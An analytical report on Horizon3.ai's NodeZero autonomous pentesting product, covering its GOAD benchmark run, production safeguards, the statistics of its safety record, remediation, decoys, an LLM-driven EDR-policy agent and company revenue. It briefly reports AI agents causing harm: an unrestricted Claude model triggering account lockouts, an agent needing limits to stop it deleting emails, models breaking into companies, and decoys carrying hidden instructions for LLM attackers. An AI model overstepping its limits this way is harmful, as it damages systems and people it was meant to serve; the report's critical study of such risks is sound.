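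If they did, the work was probably useful to customers as well. Passwords in scripts and administrators with too many rights are common problems in real companies, and Horizon3.ai says it often sees GOAD's faults in clients' networks. Deng and colleagues call GOAD the closest thing to a realistic company network among current benchmarks. It is less realistic in having so many faults on just five servers. On a real network, NodeZero might have to search thousands of correctly configured machines to find one bad setting, which can take days.

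The time to a first serious break-in can vary just as much. Horizon3.ai says that NodeZero once took over a domain in 77 seconds during a US National Security Agency programme for defence contractors. A customer therefore can't use the 14 minutes in GOAD to predict how long an attack on its own network would take. Horizon3.ai ran the GOAD test itself, but it published the instructions. A customer who doubts the result can set up the same network in two or three hours and try NodeZero on it.

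The largest difference from a real attack is that nobody was defending GOAD. Defender was running on every server and did not stop NodeZero from installing its remote access tool or copying credentials from memory. But this was probably the antivirus program that comes with Windows, not the more capable EDR product Microsoft sells to companies. Sunkavally does not say whether Defender raised any alerts. Deng and colleagues point out that real defenders can also set traps, such as fake servers and credentials, that might mislead or reveal an automated attacker.

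A security team, however, would have had only two minutes and 40 seconds to react between NodeZero's capture of the first server and its control of the first domain. In that time, someone would have had to see an alert, understand it and disconnect Castelblack. Few teams are that fast, so stopping such an attack would depend mainly on software that blocks credential theft automatically.

GOAD is also disposable. Happe and Cito's (2026) guide to repeating their experiments, *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, advises rebuilding the network after every run because cochise's actions are invasive and destructive. When dos Santos let Claude Opus 4.8 attack GOAD without NeuroSploit's restrictions, it made four password-guessing attempts that would have locked users out of their accounts on a production network. Horizon3.ai says NodeZero crashed nothing during its run, but one run on five practice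 servers is weak evidence that it would be safe on a production network.

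## Keeping an attack on a live network from doing damage

An exploit can crash the program it attacks. A crash would have done no harm on the GOAD test network, but on a production network the program might be handling a hospital's admissions. A pentest can also lock employees out of their accounts, expose private data, leave tools behind, or reach systems that the customer has no right to attack. Horizon3.ai describes safeguards against all of these, but some are much stronger than others.

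### Crashes

The main protection against crashes is that engineers test each attack before customers use it, which should catch the common failures. If an exploit crashes a certain database half the time, engineers will probably notice and either fix the exploit or leave it out. But they cannot test every combination of software version, settings and ageing hardware that customers own, and *AI in Horizon3* does not specify which ones they test.

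Customers can also turn off particular kinds of attack. According to Horizon3.ai's *Attack Configurations*, the company offers these settings partly because some attacks have "the potential to disrupt the target environment". A separate Horizon3.ai guide, *Attack Configuration*, says that if a customer turns off everything it can, NodeZero still looks for machines and uses most of its exploits, which the company has vetted for their effect on operations. NodeZero stops guessing passwords, intercepting traffic, attacking Active Directory and copying credentials out of memory.

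The most cautious settings would cause the test to miss a great deal. At the invented wholesaler, NodeZero might still find the script and get into the file server, but it would not take the IT employee's credential from the server's memory. As a result, the report would probably leave out the route to control of Active Directory, the finding the wholesaler most needs.

Some equipment is too dangerous to attack while it is running. Rapid7, a security company, gives the example of a temperature sensor in a glass factory. If a test made the sensor fail without triggering the safety system, pressure could build up and cause an explosion. Rapid7 suggests testing a copy of the servers and control logic instead. A NodeZero customer with such equipment should exclude the equipment's addresses from the test and examine it another way.

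### Locked accounts

Many organisations lock an account after several wrong passwords. Sophos' *account lockout policy*, a guide for clients of the security company's human testers, asks them to state before a test how many failures lock an account, how long the system keeps counting them, and how long the lock lasts. A lock may last ten minutes or until an administrator removes it. A careless pentest could lock people out by accident, and Microsoft's *Account lockout threshold* warns that an attacker can do so deliberately to deny them service.

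NodeZero often guesses passwords by spraying, or trying one likely password on many accounts before moving on to the next. Sunkavally (2022), in *The Undeniable Effectiveness of Password Spray*, wrote that NodeZero made at most two attempts an hour to "minimize the possibility" of lockouts. Whether that is slow enough depends on the customer's settings. Suppose five failures lock an account. Guesses half an hour apart should not add up if the count resets after 30 minutes, but if the system counts failures over a whole day, the fifth guess would come after two hours and could lock every account on NodeZero's list at once. Horizon3.ai may have refined the limit since 2022, but a customer with a strict lockout policy should check it or turn spraying off.

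### Attacks outside the agreed scope

Attacking a system without its owner's permission can be a crime, even if it happens by mistake. For an internal test, the customer's list of included and excluded addresses sets the boundary. External tests are harder, because a website with the customer's name may run on a supplier's computers. The menu in Horizon3.ai's *Troubleshooting and Support* shows a separate step for authorising external tests. NodeZero first searches for the customer's systems, and the customer then authorises the ones it may attack. This safeguard depends on the person giving authorisation, who might approve an address the company no longer controls.

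Addresses are also a poor way to limit what NodeZero does with a stolen credential, since a cloud password may work from anywhere. Customers can turn off the attacks that move from the internal network into Microsoft's cloud accounts. In *Automated testing has expanded findings but now demands better scope control*, Westmoreland (2026), a security engineer at a small consultancy, wanted more control than NodeZero offered. The consultancy had run hundreds of tests and then stopped using the product, mainly because it cost too much for what it found.

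For web applications, the customer also sets how fast NodeZero sends requests and can pause or stop a test. NodeZero skips the parts of an application that it classifies as too risky and lists them in the results, so the customer can decide whether to include them next time.

### What a test leaves behind

Horizon3.ai can destroy its own temporary cloud environment after a test, but restoring the customer's systems is harder. *Safety and Impact* warns that "production-safe does not mean that testing makes no changes". A web test might create accounts, submit posts or leave stored payloads, which are attack code saved in the application. On the wholesaler's shop, for example, NodeZero might post a product review containing code that runs in the browser of anyone who reads it. NodeZero removes some of these leftovers automatically and keeps a log so staff can remove the rest. The Azure test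 has its own instructions for manual clean-up.

The company therefore recommends starting, where possible, with a staging application, which is a copy that customers don't use. Otherwise, it suggests testing a single public application without a login, then adding accounts, beginning with the one that has the fewest rights. This advice is good, and more cautious than the launch announcement.

The most sensitive thing a network test could leave behind would be NodeZero's remote access tool. Horseman (2025), in *What 7,000+ NodeZero RAT Attempts Show Us About Cyber Security*, counted more than 7,000 attempts to install it on customers' machines in about a month. According to Horizon3.ai's documentation, NodeZero records the machine and any associated file name for each attempt, so staff have a list to check after the test. Staff also need to know about anything NodeZero leaves on purpose, such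 as decoys that raise an alert when a real intruder touches them.

### Customers' data and FedRAMP

During a test, NodeZero may come across passwords, access keys and confidential files. Horizon3.ai's *Customer Data Handling Overview* (2025) says the company encrypts the data, keeps each customer's data separate, and lets only a few support staff and engineers see test material, and only for a business reason. It also says the company destroys sensitive data within five business days and uses only anonymised, aggregated measurements for training.

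Horizon3.ai says that no sensitive data leaves the customer's environment without explicit authorisation, but it also promises to delete such data from its own temporary systems. Some sensitive data must therefore reach those systems, and perhaps the company treats the decision to run a test as authorisation. The limit of five business days for keeping raw logs also gives less protection to a customer that tests every week, because Horizon3.ai could be holding that customer's logs almost all the time.

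The results stay in the portal for longer. Even without passwords, they describe how to break into a customer's network. Horizon3.ai has more than 7,000 customers, so an intruder who got into the portal could learn about weaknesses in many organisations' networks at once.

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for assessing the security of cloud services that federal agencies use, addresses this kind of risk. Horizon3.ai says it has authorisation at the High level, which is meant for data whose exposure, corruption or loss could do severe or catastrophic harm. Assessors examine areas such as encryption, access controls, monitoring and incident response. The authorisation is good evidence that Horizon3.ai protects the data it holds.

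NodeZero's FedRAMP authorisation is not evidence that its attacks are harmless to the networks they target. FedRAMP does not certify that an exploit will never crash a customer's server, or that NodeZero will find the weaknesses that matter. Horizon3.ai's website lists a separate product called NodeZero Federal, so a private company should ask whether the authorisation covers the service it would use.

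### The record of 310,000 tests

Horizon3.ai cites its record as evidence that the attacks themselves are safe. The funding announcement refers to "310,000 tests safely executed in production". The Next Web reports that the company claims 310,000 tests "without disruption", and Grasso (2026), writing for the Italian site Hardware Upgrade, reports that the tests never caused an interruption. Both press reports are more definite than "safely", since a test could lock an account for ten minutes and still count as safe.

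Suppose the strong version is true and there were no disruptions at all. The risk could still be above zero, because a rare event may simply not have happened yet. If each test has the same probability *p* of causing a disruption, and the tests are independent, the chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 310,000 times. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

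```
(1 − p)^310,000 = 0.05
p ≈ 3 / 310,000 ≈ 1 / 103,000
```

If the risk of disruption were higher than one in 103,000 per test, a perfect record would have been less than 5% likely. For a customer that tests every week, this bound means about a 0.05% chance of disruption per year, compared with 5% for the one-in-a-thousand risk imagined earlier. The record would therefore be very reassuring if the assumptions held. Even with one disruption in 310,000 tests, the upper bound would be about one in 65,000.

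The tests are not independent, however. Horizon3.ai has run about 44 for each of its 7,000 customers, and a network that comes through the first test unharmed will probably come through the next 43. In the extreme case, some networks contain a fragile machine that NodeZero would crash in the first test, and the rest are safe. The record would then amount to 7,000 trials, and as many as one in 2,300 new customers could be at risk. The truth is probably somewhere between this case and full independence, since networks change and NodeZero gains new attacks.

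Horizon3.ai would also have to know about every disruption. Someone must notice the problem, connect it to NodeZero and report it, and the company must then agree that NodeZero caused it. If a server restarts overnight, staff may assume the server itself was faulty. If the customer's own defences detect the attack and disconnect a machine, people could reasonably disagree about what caused the outage. If the company counted only one disruption in ten, the upper bounds would be ten times higher.

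| Assumption | 95% upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|
| Independent tests; Horizon3.ai learns of every disruption | 1 in 103,000 tests |
| Independent tests; it learns of one disruption in ten | 1 in 10,300 tests |
| Risk depends only on the network; it learns of every disruption | 1 in 2,300 customers |
| Risk depends only on the network; it learns of one disruption in ten | 1 in 230 customers |

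The figure of one in ten is only an illustration, but a case from a real estate company shows how uncertain a count of disruptions can be. According to Horizon3.ai's *From Lockout to Insight* (2026), the customer's security team noticed during testing that the main administrator account on a database kept getting locked. NodeZero then found that another account had too many rights and gave access to the database administrator's password hash. Horizon3.ai presents the case as a success, and the finding was useful to the customer. But Horizon3.ai does not explain what locked the account, and the cause may have had nothing to do with NodeZero. If a pentest did cause the lockout, one person might count it as a disruption and another might consider it a minor nuisance.

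Customers also set up the tests in this record themselves. Many probably excluded fragile machines or turned off attacks that worried them, so the results may not apply to a customer that allows everything. The results also don't apply equally to every part of NodeZero. Horizon3.ai's *World's most experienced AI hacker, drives 102% ARR growth* gives a total of 225,000 tests in March 2026, so more than a quarter of the tests took place in the following five months. An exploit added in July had almost no record by August. The web application test launched three days before the company announced the August total, so that total can include very few web application tests.

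Given the record, NodeZero's network tests probably do not cause serious outages often. If they did, thousands of organisations would be unlikely to keep running them. The record does not rule out that the tests have caused some harm, so a customer for whom an hour's outage would be very expensive should check the contract to see who would pay for it.

### What predictability is worth, and what it costs

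In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into companies, which helps explain why buyers value predictable software. Matt Hartley, Horizon3.ai's chief revenue officer, told reporters that companies which had rushed to adopt AI were now asking what would happen if their own security teams became too aggressive with it. Hartley sells the alternative, but the concern is reasonable. A security manager has to persuade the people who run payroll to allow a test attack on their system, which is easier if the attack has run thousands of times and does the same thing each time.

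More flexible software needs more supervision. When Sophos built an AI agent to run a pentest, its team spent most of its time on restrictions to stop the agent from wrecking the environment or deleting the team's emails. Horizon3.ai's customers are partly paying to avoid doing this work themselves. Grasso reports that the company has spent about $100 million on research and development to make NodeZero automatic and predictable.

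These safeguards also limit what NodeZero can find. Because its network test uses a fixed catalogue of exploits, it could not write a new one for a stock-control program that one of the wholesaler's employees wrote years ago, as a human tester or an LLM agent could. The limit of two password guesses an hour also slows the test down. NodeZero can try only 48 passwords on each account in a day, and Sunkavally reports that spraying sometimes took several days to succeed. A test that ends after a few hours could miss a weak password that a patient intruder would find.

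Horizon3.ai accepts less predictability in web tests, where the Extended Agents design new requests, so customers have the most reason to start those tests on a staging copy.

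## From finding a weakness to repairing it

A pentest reduces a customer's risk only if somebody repairs the weaknesses it finds. Horizon3.ai sells NodeZero as part of a cycle of finding, fixing and verifying, but NodeZero mainly finds and verifies. In November 2026, customers' staff still had to make the fixes, sometimes with help from other companies' software. Horizon3.ai wants to automate this step too, and has published research on agents that change security settings without waiting for a person.

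### Repairs and retests

NodeZero's instructions to the invented wholesaler would probably be to delete the script from the shared folder and change the password written in it. Staff can then start a retest with one click, according to Horizon3.ai's description of its product for federal agencies. NodeZero repeats the attack that worked before and reports whether it still works.

A retest can catch a repair that only looks complete. If the wholesaler's staff deleted the script but kept the password, anyone who had already copied the password could still get into the file server. Trying the password again would reveal this, whereas just checking that the script was gone would miss it. Even a good retest shows only that the old attack no longer works. An attacker may have other routes, as on GOAD, so a customer that has made several repairs also needs a complete new test.

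In a large organisation, testers often cannot fix the weaknesses they find because the affected database or server belongs to another team. Horizon3.ai therefore passes findings to the software those teams already use. Since October 2025, Horizon3.ai (2025) has offered a connection to ServiceNow, which sends each problem to the right team. Palo Alto Networks' *NodeZero* describes a similar connection to its Cortex XSOAR, which opens an incident for every weakness that NodeZero rates high or critical and attaches the attack path and proof. In August 2025, Horizon3.ai also introduced an MCP server, which lets a customer's AI assistant work with NodeZero.

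NodeZero's integration with the security company CrowdStrike covers the whole cycle. According to CrowdStrike's *Horizon3.ai NodeZero*, findings go into CrowdStrike's system for collecting security alerts, the customer makes repairs through Fusion SOAR, which carries out predefined responses, and NodeZero retests. CrowdStrike advertises that this takes "minutes, not weeks", which is plausible for disabling an account whose password has leaked but much less so for replacing an old program that payroll depends on.

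### How often organisations check

In April 2026 Horizon3.ai (2026) reported that only 30% of organisations patch and then test to confirm that the risk has gone, based on a survey for its report *The State of Assumed Security* (2026). The respondents were 750 security professionals in Europe and the United States, both senior leaders and hands-on staff, according to the company's announcement *Executives Believe Their IT Is More Secure Than It Really Is*.

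Horizon3.ai commissioned the survey to examine a gap between confidence and reality, and it sells a product for closing that gap. Respondents were also describing their own employers' practices. It is unclear whom the 30% describes. The company's release refers to organisations, but E-ChannelNews' *Horizon3.ai* sets the figure beside one for chief information security officers (CISOs), 93% of whom said they could prove that their organisation had taken reasonable, validated steps to prevent a breach. If both figures describe CISOs, most of those who claim to have proof don't test their repairs. The contradiction is weaker if the figures come from different groups.

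Similarly, 97% of the CISOs surveyed were confident that their EDR would detect an intruder moving between machines or gaining higher privileges, but only 12% had tested this in the previous three months. If every organisation tested once a year and the tests were spread evenly, about 25% would have tested in any three-month period. A 12% share corresponds to roughly one test every two years.

NodeZero's own activity gives Horizon3.ai more data on EDR. Horseman counted about 7,000 attempts by NodeZero to install its remote access tool. Each attempt in effect tested the EDR on that machine, since good EDR should block or at least report the tool. The results depend on how customers configured their EDR as well as on the product, as Antani's example of a misconfigured computer shows.

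*Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a 2021 academic study in which Karantzas and Patsakis tried four realistic attacks on eleven commercial EDR products. Most of the products neither blocked nor logged the majority of the attacks. Prinos and Brush work for Horizon3.ai, but Karantzas and Patsakis had no NodeZero results to defend. Their study supports the survey's main point that confidence in EDR is a poor substitute for testing it.

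### Repairs by US defence suppliers

The best outside figures on repairs come from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Since 2024 its Continuous Autonomous Penetration Testing programme has given small defence contractors free NodeZero tests. Horizon3.ai enrols the contractors, who then launch the tests themselves, as it explains in *Fortifying the Defense Industrial Base (DIB)*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA*, Bailey Bickley, who leads an NSA centre's work on defending these suppliers, presented the first results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025.

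SC Media's *Free NSA cyber services program expands* (2025) reports that more than 20,000 hours of testing in the programme's first year found 50,000 vulnerabilities, and that suppliers had addressed 70% of them. Bickley said that suppliers had patched over 70% of the repaired flaws significantly faster than the industry standard. These figures mean that suppliers quickly repaired about half of all the vulnerabilities. The programme covered 200 organisations that year. If all the findings came from them, the average supplier had 250 vulnerabilities and addressed 175.

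This is a good result for small firms, many of which have few security staff. It doesn't show how much of the improvement NodeZero caused, because there was no comparison group and firms that sign up for free tests may be unusually willing to act on them. The vulnerabilities counted as "addressed" may not all have passed a retest. The remaining 15,000 vulnerabilities could also matter more than the total suggests, since an intruder may need only one.

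Horizon3.ai gives examples of suppliers that used the tests well. At a construction and engineering firm, NodeZero found a route to full control within seven minutes, and staff quickly closed it. Another firm completed more than 70 "bi-weekly" pentests in four months, or about four a week, so it must have tested several parts of its network each time or tested more often than "bi-weekly" implies.

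The NSA planned to expand the programme to 1,000 organisations in 2025, still only about 1% of the more than 100,000 companies it counts in the US defence industry. According to Defense One (2025), Bickley argued that no supplier was too small to interest foreign governments' hackers, who can scan and attack companies in bulk.

### Decoys for the weaknesses that remain

Some weaknesses will stay open for weeks or months before repair. In the meantime, NodeZero can leave decoys, which Horizon3.ai calls Tripwires, where an intruder is likely to look. These are honeytokens, pieces of fake data such as passwords or access keys. Employees have no reason to use them, so any attempt to do so is suspicious. At the wholesaler, NodeZero might put a fake password in the shared folder where it found the script.

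A pentest is a convenient time to place decoys because NodeZero has just found which folders and machines are useful to an attacker. In its August funding announcement, Horizon3.ai called decoys the cheapest, fastest and most effective way to detect AI attackers.

In *Why AI Hackers Still Fall for Simple Traps*, an interview published by Kantrowitz and sponsored by Antani's company, Antani said that expert human testers go for decoys 37% of the time and AI models 92% of the time, even though the models' output usually notes that the item might be a trap. His explanation is that the models are greedy and investigate everything. If the rates applied separately to each decoy, an expert who came across three would touch at least one about 75% of the time, and an AI attacker almost always would. In practice, someone who recognises the first decoy will be more suspicious of the next.

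Antani is describing his own company's research into a product it sells, and there is little independent evidence to compare it with. According to *Optional Traps* (2026), few studies of LLM attackers have compared a network with decoys to an equally well-protected network without them. Some researchers have hidden instructions in decoys to confuse or counter-attack an LLM. To avoid depending on how a particular model reacts to hidden text, the *Optional Traps* experiments use ordinary fake assets and a fake credential, which is closer to the Tripwires approach. Any decoy would still be less useful against a model that had learned to leave suspicious credentials alone.

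Decoys also only raise an alarm, so against an attacker as fast as NodeZero was on GOAD, the wholesaler would need software that responds automatically.

### How an LLM could choose the repair

In the longer term, Horizon3.ai wants software to make the repairs. Help Net Security's *Horizon3.ai hits $2 billion valuation in $250 million funding round* (2026) lists "autonomous blue-team agents" among the products the new money will pay for. "Blue team" is the security industry's term for defenders.

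The company's first published design adjusts EDR policies, the settings that determine what EDR blocks or records. Microsoft Defender has more than 100 basic settings. Even if each could only be on or off, there would be about 10^30 combinations, far too many to test. An LLM could propose sensible combinations, but it might also invent a setting or turn off an important one.

*Stable Agentic Control* (Prinos, Brush and colleagues, 2026), whose eight authors include Antani, describes a system designed to use an LLM's judgement while limiting the harm it can do. The LLM can choose only from a fixed catalogue of policies, and deterministic tools calculate how each choice would affect an attack graph. The tools model the problem as a game in which the defender moves first and the attacker, knowing the defence, takes the best remaining path.

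The design keeps score with three quantities:

```
S = the attacker's best expected payoff (the "game value")
θ = the defender's uncertainty about the state of the network
V = S + λθ
```

The defender wants V to be low. The weight λ sets how much uncertainty matters compared with the attacker's payoff, and Prinos and Brush set it to 1 in their later experiments. Policies that record more activity can lower V without blocking anything, because they reduce θ. New pentests also reduce θ, since NodeZero can observe directly whether an attack still works.

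Suppose an attacker has two paths, one worth 6 and the other worth 3. The attacker takes the better one, so S is 6. The defender then hardens the first path until it is worth 2. The attacker switches to the second, and S falls to 3. The defender has reduced the first path's value by 4 but lowered S by only 3, because the attacker could still use the second path.

| State of the network | First path | Second path | S |
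|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| First path hardened | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Both paths hardened | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the second path hardened | 6 | 1 | 6 |

If θ started at 1 and a new pentest lowered it to 0.5 after the first path was hardened, V would fall from 7 to 3.5.

S is the largest value in each row, so a policy that only lowers the value of paths can never raise S, however badly the LLM chooses. It may leave S unchanged, as in the last row, where hardening the second path alone leaves the attacker with the path worth 6.

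The full proof also covers uncertainty and an attacker who changes tactics. It treats V as a Lyapunov function, which is used in control theory to show that a system settles down. The paper proves that the defender's choices can steer the system, that the defender can learn the system's state from incomplete data, and that an attacker's interference can have only a limited effect on V. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and has no gaps. The paper also extends the result to any LLM and any attacker, provided that both choose from the catalogues.

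The mathematics is therefore very reliable, but it applies to the attack graph, which can be wrong. The graph may be missing a path that NodeZero never found, or a policy may do less on a real computer than the tools assume. A policy could also interfere with another defence and make some path easier, which would violate the assumption behind the guarantee.

### The cost of blocking legitimate work

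EDR policies can block employees' legitimate work as well as attacks. The wholesaler's IT staff might install updates by running commands on other computers, a method that attackers also use. A policy that blocked such commands would lower S and might leave hundreds of machines without updates. V has no term for that harm, so a stricter policy never scores worse than a milder one.

Prinos and Brush partly deal with the problem in their later experiments by giving the agent a budget of 0.66 per round for changing policies. Switching a policy to blocking uses 0.33 if it was off and 0.20 if it was already logging what it would have blocked. The agent can therefore switch two policies from off or three from logging in a round, but it can't turn on the whole catalogue at once. Turning a policy off uses only 0.02, so mistakes are easy to undo.

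These costs mainly represent engineers' time. They include the 30 days that Microsoft recommends running a policy in logging mode, so that staff can find the legitimate programs it would block and make exceptions for them. But the cost is the same for every policy and organisation, so a rule that would stop the payroll program has the same cost as one that would affect nobody.

Other models do count the harm to users. In *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026), the defender decides how strict to make each control, and extreme settings delay attackers but carry a heavy penalty for legitimate users. In the example with two paths, hardening the first path reduces S by 3. If the hardening also caused lost work worth 4 on the same scale, the defender would do better to leave that path alone or look for a different repair. Lost work is hard to quantify,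 but leaving it out treats it as zero.

### What the experiments tested

*Stable Agentic Control* reports separate experiments on the stability of the system and on how well it defends. They used different data.

| What the researchers tested | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The stability claims | 282 attack graphs from real organisations | All the claims held, with some margin |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent | Paired records of attacks and EDR responses; 40 runs | S was 59% lower than with a simple automatic method |
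| Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model | 40 further runs | Worse values of S, but no choice outside the catalogue |

The 59% is the reduction in the attacker's payoff when Claude chose the policies instead of the simple method. If the payoff was 10 under the simple method, it was 4.1 under Claude. This does not mean that 59% fewer attacks would succeed, or that a network with the agent is 59% safer than one without it.

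The simple method was greedy: it took whichever step looked best at the time. Such a method can get stuck. If two paths are each worth 6, hardening either one leaves S at 6, so a greedy method may harden neither, even though hardening both would help a great deal. Claude may have gained its advantage in situations like this. A stronger test would compare Claude with a program that tries every combination within the budget. The catalogue in the later experiments has 26 policies, so if each applies to the whole network, there are only a few hundred ways to switch on one or two of them. Deterministic tools could probably check them all without an LLM.

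All 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 4, across four settings for how random the model's answers are, ended with the same value of S. This is good evidence of consistency, but the runs were repeated attempts at the same problem, so they don't show that Claude would do equally well on 40 different networks. The paired records probably came from a GOAD laboratory, where the same team collected such records for its next paper.

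In its press release of 6 May, Horizon3.ai (2026) combines results from different experiments. The company says it validated the results on 161 organisations in 25 industries and lists the 59% reduction among them, so a reader would naturally conclude that the agent had reduced risk by 59% at those organisations. However, the 161 organisations appear to be the source of the 282 graphs, which the researchers used to test stability in a separate experiment.

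The press release also overstates the stability results. Horizon3.ai reports that every policy change on more than 250 real graphs made the defender's position "strictly better". This may be true of those graphs, but the argument about the largest value guarantees only that S does not get worse. The company's shorter account, *Autonomous AI Cyber Defense You Can Trust in Production*, says more carefully that defences improve in normal operation and that the system stays within bounds under attack.

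Horizon3.ai also reports more than 420 deployments without a single policy from outside the catalogue. Because the design enforces the catalogue, this result shows that the restriction works but doesn't show that the LLMs have good judgement. Haiku operated under the same limits as the larger model and still chose a weaker defence. Customers who pick a cheap model because of the press release's claim that "safety is independent of model capability" may therefore get less protection.

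### Trying the agents against Microsoft Defender

In June, Prinos and Brush published a more realistic trial on an enlarged, eight-machine GOAD. They protected it with Defender XDR, Microsoft's EDR product for companies, and ran 20 NodeZero pentests over nine days. The LLMs Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Foundation-Sec-8B, a small security model from Cisco, took turns as the defending agent. After each attack, the agent received the results and chose new policies, until no suitable ones were left.

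Rules chosen by Claude accounted for 1.8% of the recorded blocks in its trials, and rules chosen by the Cisco model accounted for 0.7% in its own. Almost all the rest came from Defender's automatic response, which cuts off accounts that appear to be under an attacker's control. The agents could not configure that response.

One of the rules, meant to prevent the theft of credentials from memory, seems to have caught none of NodeZero's 370 attempts to copy credentials. It fired 55 times during those attempts, but on ordinary Windows and Azure processes, not on NodeZero's tools. A second rule, against remote commands, did better. It fired 47 times during 66 such actions, mostly on processes that NodeZero had started. Defender records these events at most once an hour for each process, so the rules may have blocked more than the logs show.

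These results matter for the 59% figure because S depends on each policy's expected effect. In the two-path example, the tools might calculate that a rule reduces the first path from 6 to 2. If the rule fires on the wrong programs, the path is still worth 6 to a real attacker. Prinos and Brush recommend using measurements to correct each policy's expected effect, which would make the calculation more trustworthy.

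The experiment also shows how an agent could cause trouble on a production network. In all four of its trials, Claude used its whole first-round budget to switch two policies straight from off to blocking, without the month of logging that Microsoft recommends. One of them was the rule that fired on ordinary Windows processes. Nobody was using the laboratory's computers for work, so the experiment could not show whether such blocks would have disrupted a business.

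The Cisco model had the opposite problem in one trial. It made only one choice, to leave a protection switched off, and then the experiment ended. The model met the architecture's standard for safe behaviour because it had stayed inside the catalogue and made nothing worse, but it added no protection.

Defender's automatic response made it hard to judge either agent. It blocked 111 actions in a test on 18 May and 991 on 20 May, although nobody had changed the settings and no agent policies were in force. In some early trials, after alerts from previous tests had built up, Defender isolated machines and stopped NodeZero's attacks so quickly that the pentests produced almost no results, so the researchers had to clear the alerts between runs. NodeZero's 2025 run on GOAD is therefore a poor guide to how NodeZero would fare against a company's full EDR.

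Horizon3.ai deserves credit for publishing results that are less flattering than its press release from a month earlier. Prinos and Brush present the work as a way to evaluate defending agents, and it is valuable for that purpose. So far, it gives little reason to believe that these agents make a well-protected network much safer.

### What customers can use

In the May press release, Horizon3.ai said that NodeZero "can now autonomously adjust EDR policies". Later announcements suggest that the company had demonstrated this ability but not yet made it available to customers. In August, the company still listed the repair agents as something to develop, and none of the announcements from 5 August to 19 November on its *News* and *Press Releases* pages introduces one. In October, Horizon3.ai described learning loops between attacking and defending AI as part of its next phase of investment.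 The laboratory it opened in November will research how to keep such systems safe and controllable in production. The company could have released a repair agent without a press release, but it announced a new office in Chicago, so it would probably have announced a working repair agent too.

The connections to other companies' software have shipped. Horizon3.ai announced the one with CrowdStrike's alert system in September and the one with Cortex XSOAR in October. A customer that wants automatic repairs can use tools like these, but its staff must first decide which repairs are safe to automate. The wholesaler might let the software disable any account whose password NodeZero finds in a shared folder, unless a business program uses that account. It might still have a person make any changes to the payroll server.

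## Revenue, customers and the $2 billion valuation

Horizon3.ai was still developing its repair agents when it raised the $250 million, so its revenue had to come from testing and related features. The company is private and does not publish accounts, but it announces growth rates, customer numbers and some measures of customer spending, which allow a rough check of the $2 billion valuation.

### Subscriptions and resellers

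The usual measure of a subscription business is annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the subscriptions in force on a given date. If the invented wholesaler signed up for the $40,000 yearly plan on 31 December, ARR would rise by $40,000 that day, although Horizon3.ai would have earned almost none of the money yet.

Horizon3.ai sells subscriptions directly and through managed security service providers (MSSPs), which run security for other organisations. MSSPs serve about 70% of its customers, according to *Horizon3.ai’s NodeZero®, the World’s Most Experienced AI Hacker, Drives 102% ARR Growth*, a release from March 2026. An MSSP might run NodeZero every week for 30 small companies, explain the findings to each and charge for the repairs. This means Horizon3.ai needs fewer salespeople. Antani says such partners matter especially abroad, where customers value local relationships.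 The British security company NCC Group (2026) announced in April that it was Horizon3.ai's global partner of the year for the second time running. In SecurityWeek's *Horizon3 Raises $250 Million to Fund Continuing Growth*, Hartley says a top priority for the new money is reaching more customers through service providers and telecoms companies.

Customers served by MSSPs probably pay much less than direct customers. In the last quarter of the fiscal year, channel partners originated 32% of bookings (the value of newly signed contracts), less than half the MSSPs' share of customers. The comparison is rough, since an MSSP may serve a customer that Horizon3.ai's own staff found. Selling through MSSPs is also risky, because an MSSP that switched to a rival product could take all 30 of its clients with it.

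### What happens to $100 of revenue

In its March release, Horizon3.ai reported gross dollar retention of 94% and net dollar retention of 125%. Gross dollar retention is the share of existing customers' revenue that remains a year later, after cancellations and reductions but ignoring any increases, so it cannot exceed 100%. Net dollar retention includes the increases, and both measures exclude new customers.

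Suppose a group of customers pays $100 in total. A year later, cancellations and smaller contracts have removed $6, which leaves $94. Other customers in the group now pay $31 more to cover additional machines or kinds of test, bringing the total to $125.

ARR grew by 102% in the same fiscal year. If the retention figures cover the whole company and the same period, existing customers accounted for 25 percentage points of that growth and new customers for the other 77. This reliance on new customers helps explain why most of the new money will go to sales.

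Both retention figures depend on who counts as a customer. Suppose an MSSP pays $10 for each of ten clients, then loses two and signs three new ones. If the MSSP is the customer, its payment has risen from $100 to $110, so gross retention is 100% and net retention is 110%. If each client is a customer, both figures are 80%, and the three new clients count as new business. Horizon3.ai does not say which method it uses, and the choice could make a large difference because 70% of its customers come through MSSPs.

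### Growth and customer numbers

Horizon3.ai has reported growth every few months since the previous funding round, each time as a percentage increase on a year earlier.

| Announced | Growth in ARR | Organisations using NodeZero |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Over 100% | Over 3,000 |
| September 2025 | 137%, for the first half of 2025 | Nearly 4,000 |
| January 2026 | Not given | Nearly 5,000 |
| March 2026 | 102%, for fiscal 2026 | More than 5,200 |
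| August 2026 | 120% | More than 7,000 |

The September figures come from *Horizon3.ai Reports Record 1H 2025 Results, Proving NodeZero’s Enterprise-Scale Impact*, and the January count from *Horizon3.ai Secures Investment from Prosperity7 Ventures*. The table shows that the company has roughly doubled every year. Because the reporting periods overlap, the figures are not evidence that growth slowed sharply and then recovered. Growth was faster earlier, from a much smaller base. The September release cites a ranking by the business magazine *Inc.* that lists Horizon3.ai's three-year growth as 2,962%, an average of more than 200% a year.

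The customer counts published in August differ. SiliconANGLE reported more than 6,500 on the day that Horizon3.ai announced more than 7,000, and press figures go as high as about 7,200. The lower number may be older. It is even less certain how many of these organisations pay, because the total may include the small defence contractors that get NodeZero free through the NSA's programme.

Revenue has grown faster than the number of customers. Customer numbers rose by roughly 75% between September 2025 and August 2026, while ARR rose by 120% over about a year, so the average customer was probably paying around a quarter more. Larger companies may account for much of that increase. Horizon3.ai reported that its business with large enterprises grew by 485% in the year to mid-2025, and that NodeZero had tested more than 100,000 network addresses in a single run for a city's transport authority.

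### How large is ARR?

The company's announcements give growth rates but no dollar amounts. SiliconANGLE noted this in 2025, describing the growth as coming "off an undisclosed base". Press reports have since put ARR near $100 million, but the August announcement does not confirm that figure.

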